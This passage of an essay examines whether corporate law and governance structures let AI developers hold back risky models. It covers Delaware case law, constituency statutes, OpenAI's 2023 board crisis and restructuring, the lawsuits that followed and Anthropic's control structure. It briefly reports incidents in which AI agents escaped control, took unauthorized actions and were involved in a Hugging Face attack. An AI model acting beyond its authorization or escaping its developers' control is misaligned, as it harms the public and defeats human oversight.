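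Leo Strine, a former chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, thinks the same principle governs everything a board does, even though courts enforce it less strictly outside a sale. He wrote in a 2012 article that the duty of loyalty requires directors "to pursue a good faith strategy to maximize profits for the stockholders" (quoted in Rhee 2018). In his view, directors may treat workers or the public well only as a means to that end.

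According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Dangers of Denial*, Strine also argued in 2015 that stockholders are the only group with any power over directors under Delaware's corporation law. They elect the board, vote on mergers and can sue. Strine thought that people who wanted companies to protect others should change those rules, and that it was dangerous to pretend directors could already look after everyone's interests. Miller (2023) writes more bluntly that a lawyer who told directors they need not always manage for the stockholders' benefit would "undoubtedly commit malpractice".

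### The case that the law rarely stops a board

The judges in *Dodge* refused to stop Ford's expansion, which included a smelter that might have saved $9 or $10 a car. Their opinion sets out an early form of the business judgment rule, under which directors may reinvest profits as they think best unless they act in bad faith or abuse their discretion. Henry Ford lost on the dividend largely because he had described his plans as a kind of charity.

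Roe (2021) argues that Henry Ford, in *Dodge v. Ford*, had a good commercial reason, besides the charitable one he gave, that he couldn't admit in court. His very profitable near-monopoly needed cash to build a huge factory and to pay high wages that would keep workers from organizing. Saying so would have damaged the brand with workers and customers. If Roe is right, Ford used charity as a cover for profit in the best-known case against corporate charity. An AI board might do the opposite and describe a decision it made for the public's sake as good business.

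The *eBay* decision is also narrower than its most quoted line suggests, and it did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements. The judge wrote that under the business judgment rule he would not question a rational view that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture would eventually benefit stockholders. He reviewed the poison pill more strictly because directors can use one to protect themselves, and he found that the two men had adopted it to punish eBay for competing. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court also cancelled a share issue that diluted eBay but upheld a change to the board's elections that kept eBay from choosing a director by itself.

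Lynn Stout, a law professor, made the best-known argument that directors have no enforceable duty to maximize profit. Stout read the famous sentence in *Dodge* as a passing remark in a case that was really about a controlling shareholder's unfairness to the minority. In a debate with Macey, published as *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008), Stout claimed that no modern jurisdiction followed the rule. Berger adds that no statute requires directors to maximize shareholder value. Henderson takes a middle position in *Everything Old is New Again* (2007), arguing that maximizing shareholders' wealth is a standard for how directors should behave, but that courts protect many decisions that fall short of it.

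The *eBay* decision came two years after that debate and makes Stout's claim harder to defend, at least in Delaware. Stephen Bainbridge, who replied to Stout in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022), seems to have the better argument about what directors are supposed to aim for, but Stout was closer to the truth about what a court will stop. Even Strine accepts much of this. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) explain that, apart from conflicts of interest and fundamental transactions such as mergers, corporate statutes gave managers broad discretion to take up new product lines and to abandon old ones, a much bigger step than delaying a product for six months.

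### A six-month wait and a permanent sacrifice

Suppose the company in the running example is an ordinary Delaware corporation worth $1 trillion. Waiting six months while rivals carry on costs it $8 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster. If the disaster would destroy the company, because customers would flee or the government would shut it down, waiting spares shareholders an expected loss of $10 billion, which is more than the delay costs. The directors can then truthfully record that the delay protects the company's long-term value.

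The figures were much less favourable in the earlier version of the example, where the company expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, so waiting saved it just $500 million. A shareholder who sued over the remaining $7.5 billion would probably still lose. The business judgment rule would protect the directors as long as they honestly believed that an accident could cost the company more than forecast. They could easily believe this, because the technology is new and nobody can measure the danger well.

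Now suppose the board decides never to release the model and announces that shareholders will be permanently poorer, that it expects no commercial benefit, and that it is acting purely for humanity. This is close to the policy the judge in *eBay* rejected, which "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" sought not to maximize the company's economic value. The directors may also be personally liable for damages. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court held, in a case about Disney, that deliberately acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests is bad faith, and a company's charter cannot shield directors from damages for bad faith.

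A court would still be unlikely to order the company to release the model, since that would mean running the business. It might instead make the company pay spare cash to shareholders, as in *Dodge*. The threat of damages would matter more, and the board's lawyers would tell it to find a commercial reason for withholding the model before voting. That is simple for the worst dangers, because a catastrophe that killed millions would hurt shareholders too. It is harder when the expected victims are strangers who could never prove what caused their losses, because even an accident would then cost the company little.

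| Decision by an ordinary Delaware board | How a court reviews it | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits six months to avoid an accident that would hurt the company | Business judgment rule | The board wins |
| Gives up the product for good and disclaims any benefit to shareholders | The board may lose the rule's protection because of bad faith | The directors are in serious danger of losing |
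| Uses a poison pill to stop a bidder who would end its cautious policy | The directors must show a real threat and a reasonable response | Uncertain; they need a link to shareholder value |
| Takes a lower cash bid because the buyer is safer for the public | *Revlon* | The shareholders win |

The third decision shows how the law could undo restraint indirectly. If a delay made the shares cheap, a bidder could offer to buy the company and launch the model at once. If the board tried to block the bid, the court would examine that decision much more closely than the decision to delay. This danger is remote for the frontier developers at present, because they are very expensive and founders or special bodies control most of them.

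### What directors did when states gave them permission

More than thirty US states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of workers, customers, communities and others. Most date from the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, and labour unions supported them in the hope that boards would protect jobs. Delaware never passed one. These statutes are a test of how boards act when the law permits them to consider other interests but does not require it.

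Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined every sale of a public company to a private equity firm between 2000 and 2019 that was worth at least $50 million and fell under such a statute, excluding states where companies could opt in or out. They read the merger agreement and the shareholder documents for each of the resulting 110 deals in 17 states. Private equity buyers borrow heavily and have strong reasons to cut costs. One study they cite found that employment at public companies fell by 13%, relative to comparable firms, in the two years after such a purchase. A board that cared about its workers therefore had reason to negotiate protections for them.

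The boards negotiated with the eventual buyer for more than six months on average, and the price improved in 78% of the deals. Shareholders received an average premium of 30% over the earlier share price. The median team of executives made $13 million on its shares and $8 million in other payments.

Other people got almost nothing. In 97% of the deals the buyer accepted no limit on firing workers. No agreement protected suppliers, creditors or the environment, and the only promise to customers was to keep one company's privacy policy. In 8% of the deals the buyer promised not to move the headquarters, but the promise was vague and the community could not enforce it. About two-thirds of the agreements maintained pay for workers who stayed, typically for a year, though the workers usually had no right to enforce that either.

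Of the 58 deals in states whose courts had expressly rejected *Revlon*, 95% put no limit on firing, so fear that a court would apply it anyway probably doesn't explain the lack of protections. Bebchuk and colleagues also found hardly any protections in 30 deals where the premium was above 25% and more than 70% of all shares supported the deal. Those boards had room to give something to workers, so fear of losing the shareholder vote probably doesn't explain it either. Protections were no more common in the 16 deals from 2017 to 2019, when executives were talking a great deal about serving everyone. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that directors had no incentive to use their permission.

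The study covers only completed sales, so it misses any board that refused to sell in order to protect its workers. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such a board could have sold with protections instead, which is a fair answer if buyers would have agreed to them. A larger problem with applying the result to AI is that a sale is an unusually bad test of public spirit. The directors are about to leave with a large payment, and the shareholders will not benefit if the company later treats people well. A board that delays a model stays in charge and has its own reputation to protect. The study is strong evidence that permission alone does little when financial incentives favor ignoring it, but an AI board might use that permission somewhat more often.

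Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016), in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, found that companies did produce more patents under the same statutes, and that later patents cited each of those patents more often. Because states passed the statutes in different years, the researchers could compare companies before and after their state acted with companies incorporated in states that had not. They think that directors with more freedom tolerated more experiments and that employees became more inventive.

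That result suggests that permission can matter, but not that it leads to restraint. An AI board with more freedom from shareholders might fund long-term safety research, or it might train a bigger model. Many states also passed other anti-takeover laws in the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of these statutes. Conti and Novelli (2022) say the effect of such an orientation on technology investment is still debated. Aswani's research on the same statutes suggests they may entrench managers and make companies less open, which would be a problem in an industry where outsiders already struggle to learn what a model can do.

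### Legal duty and shareholder power

A constituency statute in Delaware would change which interests directors may lawfully consider, but directors would still have personal reasons to avoid a costly delay. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and could replace them for choosing the delay. A director with $5 million in stock would lose $500,000 if the delay cut the share price by 10%.

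Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has had a constituency statute since 2006 that mentions both society and the environment. SpaceX's directors can therefore consider the dangers an AI model poses to the public, even though the company is not a benefit corporation. But Elon Musk controls the shareholder vote, so the directors' legal freedom to delay a model would make very little difference if he wanted to release it.

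Corporate law seldom stops a board from delaying a release temporarily, so a reform that only gave directors more permission would probably change few decisions. Protecting directors from lawsuits has the same weakness. It would help a board that wanted to sacrifice profit openly and permanently or accept a lower bid from a safer buyer, and it might reassure directors whose lawyers were overcautious. But it would equally protect a board that released a model without discussing the warnings about it.

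States are already competing to offer such protection. Lipton (2025) notes that several prominent cases, some involving Musk, have led people to question Delaware's neutrality. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. In a $1 trillion company, that threshold is $30 billion of stock. No widespread shift toward corporate caution has followed.

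Changing who controls the board is a more fundamental reform. If people with no financial stake choose the directors, investors can't vote the directors out for delaying a launch by six months. But the people choosing must want restraint and know enough to ask for it, and the directors' pay must not discourage it. A director appointed by a charity but paid in company stock still has a reason to launch. Paying directors in cash would be a small reform that requires no new theory of what companies are for.

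A requirement to hold back, whether from a safety law or a stronger duty to the public, can also bind directors who would prefer to release the model. Corporate law reinforces the requirement, because directors may not knowingly break the law to make money, as Strine wrote as a judge in a 2011 case that followed a coal-mine explosion that killed 29 people. A board that decided to release a forbidden model and pay the fine would therefore breach its duty of loyalty, even if the release was profitable. Shareholders who profited from the breach would have little reason to sue, so a regulator would still have to enforce the requirement.

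## What happened when OpenAI's mission met market pressure

OpenAI has already tried much of what these reformers want. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board's legal duty was to the mission, no shareholder could vote its members out, and its outside directors owned no part of the business. That November the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, but five days later it agreed to take him back.

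### A charity with a company inside it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. Backers pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received about $130 million in donations, far too little to train large models.

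In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. OpenAI capped their returns, limiting the first investors to 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement ranked the mission above profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and committed about $10 billion more in January 2023, without getting a seat on the board.

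These terms limited what investors could take out of the company and what they could demand from its directors. But OpenAI still needed investors' money, and it ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Employees held stakes too, so their wealth came to depend on the company's value.

### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public. Brockman resigned that day.

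Executives and investors pressed the board all weekend to reverse its decision. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

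Late on Tuesday the board gave in. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined.

| Party | What it could do | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board | Dismiss and appoint the chief executive; refuse to resign | A way to keep the staff, money and computing power |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff, supply their computers and keep using OpenAI's technology under licence | A vote on the board |
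| Other investors | Call off a planned purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion | A vote on the board |
| Employees | Leave together for jobs that Microsoft had offered them | A vote on the board |

Only the board had the legal right to decide, and it lost without a court case. Signing a letter is easy, and some of the 700 who signed might have stayed if the board had held out. But the directors could not easily risk it, because if most of the staff did leave, the work would continue at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no charitable mission. Standing firm might have destroyed OpenAI without slowing AI development very much.

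The letter also doesn't show why people signed it. Many employees admired Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly, and many were about to sell shares whose price would collapse if the company failed.

### Why the dismissal is an imperfect test of restraint

Shear said the board did not dismiss Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

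Toner later said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, the dispute had some bearing on restraint even though it wasn't a decision to wait, because directors can't sensibly decide whether to wait if they can't trust what they are told about safety.

Removing Altman, a popular founder, was in one respect harder than a six-month delay would have been. It put the whole of OpenAI at risk, whereas waiting in the running example costs a $1 trillion company $8 billion, or less than 1% of its value. Employees who rebelled over Altman might have accepted a delay, especially if the directors had shown them alarming test results. By 2026, some might even have asked for one. That year, according to the California Attorney General, current and former employees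 warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the near future.

The episode is better evidence for a narrower claim, that legal control of a developer is not always enough to carry out a decision its staff and funders oppose.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024, under pressure from investors, OpenAI set out to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Those who invested in its October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI accepted these terms because it wanted the money, though neither the law nor the investors forced it to. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) described its changes of structure as taking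 place amid intense competition from for-profit companies.

As a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, OpenAI had to satisfy both states' attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse the recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation.

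In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The office has an interest in taking credit, but the San Mateo Daily Journal gives much the same account and adds that OpenAI had been talking to other nonprofit groups. Musk's lawsuit was also pending. Of these parties, the attorneys general had the most direct leverage, because they could ask a court to block a transaction on which billions of dollars of investment depended, and a delay would hurt OpenAI but barely affect the states.

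The conversion went ahead on October 28, 2025. The for-profit arm became a PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 27%. At OpenAI's valuation at the time, $500 billion, the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion.

In exchange, the caps on investors' profits disappeared. The foundation used to have a claim on all profits above the caps. It now owns about a quarter of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI makes moderate profits, the foundation probably does better than before. If AI makes the company richer than any in history, which is the outcome the caps were designed for, private investors keep far more of the money than they would have before, and they have more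 to gain if OpenAI gets there before its competitors.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta attached conditions to their decision not to object. Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement that neither side can end alone.

The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, without balancing it against stockholders' financial interests or anything else, as PBC directors usually would. Critics of the restructuring had wanted the mission to rank above profit in every decision, but they got this only for decisions about safety and security.

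In the running example, an ordinary PBC board could count the $8 billion cost of waiting as a reason to launch. OpenAI's board is not allowed to, at least if it treats the decision as a safety issue. But the memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, so the directors could call the launch date a commercial question. They could also decide that launching would serve the mission better than waiting, as directors could under any clause that ranks the mission first.

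Under a second condition, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to be more independent of the business, can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and must receive all the information its directors get. The other members may sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's.

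Several of the remaining conditions protect the structure. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the stated mission or sell the business. The foundation's board can agree to give up control, but it must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before consenting. The state can't veto the change, but the notice gives it time to go to court, and OpenAI has to reimburse its reasonable costs of reviewing the change.

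The company must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, twice as often as Delaware requires of a PBC by default. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

Bonta can take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, which gives someone besides shareholders a way to enforce the mission. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach. It also gives rights only to the parties, so if a future attorney general has little interest in OpenAI, nobody else can enforce it.

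### The first year under the conditions

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because no one had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. A year after the agreement, *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit by critics of the deal, found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, were not also on the company's board. The foundation had appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. Two bank executives had joined both boards in July.

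The audit also objects to business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold shares. Its largest example is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which came about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't prohibit such deals. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training to remind them that their duty is to the mission, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide the training.

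The critics overstate their case in places. The memorandum has no clause requiring the foundation to staff its safety committee properly, though they write that it does. It does require the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees and research the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This may be more useful than a staffing requirement, because a determined committee could borrow OpenAI's own engineers to examine a model.

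It is hard to tell from outside whether the committee has become determined. The best evidence would be a model that it stopped over the objections of the company's managers, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to announce such a decision. Outsiders would also not know if the committee had privately persuaded managers to wait.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning his donations into a commercial business, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion.

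OpenAI disputed Musk's right to bring the case as well as its substance. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had donated the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. In earlier filings, the company said Musk was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general who had approved the restructuring (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*).

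After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims on May 18, 2026. It found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing and, according to Fortune (2026), did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult.

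The deadline for suing mattered because OpenAI had changed in stages. The Daily Journal reported that Musk dated the breach to Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the limits on profit. OpenAI replied that he had known enough to sue much earlier, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and it set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Before trial, the judge twice refused to end the case on this ground because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

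This makes it harder to rely on private lawsuits to keep a developer to its mission. A donor who sues at the first change may have little to complain about yet, but one who waits until the change is plain may be too late to sue. It took a rival billionaire to test OpenAI's promises in court, and even he sued too late, which counts against relying on donors. The verdict is not evidence that OpenAI kept those promises.

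### California's lawsuit

Bonta has since sued OpenAI himself. His complaint of November 16, 2026 concerns the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Its two named defendants are the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is meant to keep the company safe.

The suit does not depend on the restructuring conditions, because California could bring its unfair competition and public nuisance claims against a company with no mission. Bonta could have sued over the memorandum in the same court. He may have preferred consumer law because it is easier to prove that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading than that its directors weighed money in a decision about safety. The memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, so he can still use it later.

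Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices the state challenges. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, gives the civil penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers as one violation each, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably affect the company more than the smaller penalty and perhaps less than the larger one.

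OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. This is a weak defence, since other companies' failures don't excuse its own. It is a more reasonable objection to the remedy, because an order against OpenAI alone, like the one Florida is seeking, would leave its rivals free to carry on.

### Three ways to read the case

On one reading, market pressure overrode the board's legal authority. Nobody disputed that the board could dismiss Altman in 2023, but a job offer and a share sale were enough to undo the decision. Investors later wrote the end of the old structure into their contracts. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. Toner and McCauley similarly wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand profit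 incentives and that governments should regulate.

The facts support the first half of that advice better than the second. The pressure in those five days came from employees who could move and from the money they stood to lose, not from a competitor about to take OpenAI's lead. A safety law would not have changed the employees' ability to move or the money at stake. It would have helped in a different dispute. If the board had ordered a six-month delay and the law had held Microsoft to the same delay, employees could not have launched the model any sooner by leaving.

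Another explanation is the board's design and the way it acted. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and OpenAI had not replaced them, so four people could make the decision. They did not prepare the staff or Microsoft for it. Employees heard a great deal from other people but only one vague sentence of explanation from the board, although Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors.

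Better preparation might have changed the result. Explaining itself would have cost the board little money, though it might have exposed the directors to a lawsuit and their sources to retaliation. The other flaws were harder to avoid. Microsoft would probably not have invested billions without a right to use the technology, and engineers with offers from Google expected shares. Much of what looks like bad design was needed to compete, which makes this reading more like the first.

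A third reading credits public officials. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's oversight, which the abandoned plan would have ended, and obtained the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. OpenAI needed something from them and could not get around them by hiring, so they succeeded where the 2023 board had failed. But San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that critics consider the nonprofit's control only nominal, and the July 2026 attack happened while all the main conditions were in force. So far the officials can show that they secured powers, some of which OpenAI had before they intervened, but not that anyone has used those powers to hold back a model.

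Bonta may still act on the deal. He relied on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him when he decided not to object, and he reserved all his rights. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

A board that tried to dismiss Altman today would face employees with even more to lose, since OpenAI's value rose from $86 billion to about $840 billion by June 2026. Microsoft would have somewhat less influence, because it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in the October 2025 deal. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported. The safety committee can now halt one model without dismissing anyone, and employees would have much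 less reason to revolt over that if the committee told them why.

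## What Anthropic and other developers do when restraint is costly

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. Google, Meta and xAI are ordinary corporations facing the same competition, so comparing them with Anthropic and OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of whether a developer's legal purpose matters when holding back costs money.

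### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a single share that pays them nothing and that new stock cannot dilute.

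If the board voted on a six-month wait, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and investors could not remove them for it. According to the prospectus, people who buy the shares offered to the public "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold stock with no vote on general matters.

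The trust's majority is weaker than it sounds. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The six remaining directors could therefore have split evenly, in which case the chief executive, Amodei, would normally have broken the tie. Zinner adds that filling one of the four seats requires extra approval, so the trust may not be able to fill it alone.

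The trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have no financial stake in the company, which removes one reason to hurry, but none of them made a career in AI research. They would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff or hire experts to judge whether their directors were being careful enough.

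Fortune (2026) reported that before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement. The charter did not grant this power, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that carries votes only on certain matters.

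Founders and employees probably care more about the mission than outside investors do, so giving them a say in whether to overrule Anthropic's trust looks like an improvement. But it also gives a veto to the people the trust is meant to check. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and still forced their board to back down by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a formal role in overruling the trust.

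The founders' control has limits too. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, it is voted the way the public shareholders vote, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still have about $4 billion that depends on the share price.

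### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The offering and a private sale of non-voting stock to seven technology companies together raised about $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic states on the first page of its October prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of others. That disclosure should help the board in court. The founders of craigslist lost to eBay partly because they had taken an investor's money as an ordinary for-profit company, whereas Anthropic had told its investors before they bought shares that it might put other people's interests ahead of theirs.

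The filing also describes the consequences of one such decision. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In the prospectus, which Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers might delay or cancel purchases.

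The prospectus was more cautious about slowing down than Amodei's essays were. Mowshowitz reads it as promising embedded evaluators but treating the rest of pacing as something only the whole industry can do. He also says Anthropic uses it to tell investors that the core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A board that later slowed this work for safety would be delaying what the company had told shareholders was essential.

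Anthropic has the money to withstand a delay, but it has also committed to growing. An amended filing on November 2 listed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $71 billion of its commitments falls due in the year from September 30, slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level of $17 billion. The cash from the listing easily covers that year. The later years require much higher sales, so a long pause would alarm the company's suppliers, even though their shares carry no vote. Zinner notes that those suppliers have contractual rights over financing, delivery and unpaid rent, though there is no sign that any has used them to hurry Anthropic.

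### What Anthropic's restraint has cost and achieved

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published an essay announcing the training delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports other measures from the essay. Anthropic has paused model launches and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

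Outsiders can only guess what the training delay costs. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. If the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, it would reduce revenue in a $17 billion quarter by about $2.7 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the company can keep selling its existing models and improving them in other ways. A comment on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the loss may also have been small because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. In the model, s is small when the main rival has also slowed down.

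The safety benefit may also be small. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The delay covers one large training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. But the estimate measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed, and the delay would be much more valuable if the security work done in those six weeks prevented a theft of the model's weights.

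The 14-day wait could matter more, although it attracted less attention. The same forecasters expect that if Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait would apply to every major new model, so the lost time would accumulate. It is currently an experiment that Anthropic can end.

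Earlier in the year, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). About two weeks before it disclosed the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

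Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. At the start of September, the only two leading developers that had disclosed a training pause were both PBCs. Meta had also reported agents escaping but had not disclosed a pause. This is weak evidence that the PBC form encourages restraint, because Google, Meta or xAI could have paused without telling anyone. The two PBCs were also preparing to sell shares to the public and had unusually strong reasons to show that they had their agents under control.

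### Restraint that ended when rivals caught up

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 allows a more revealing comparison, because a PBC and an ordinary company both faced it while holding back chatbots of their own. Anthropic, the PBC, had finished training its first version of Claude that spring and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google had announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had also declined to offer it to the general public, partly because a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

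Both companies gave up a chance to be first, then released a product soon after a rival did, as the market diagnosis predicts. Their reasons for waiting differed, and Google's was at least partly commercial, but neither company waited long once customers could get a chatbot elsewhere.

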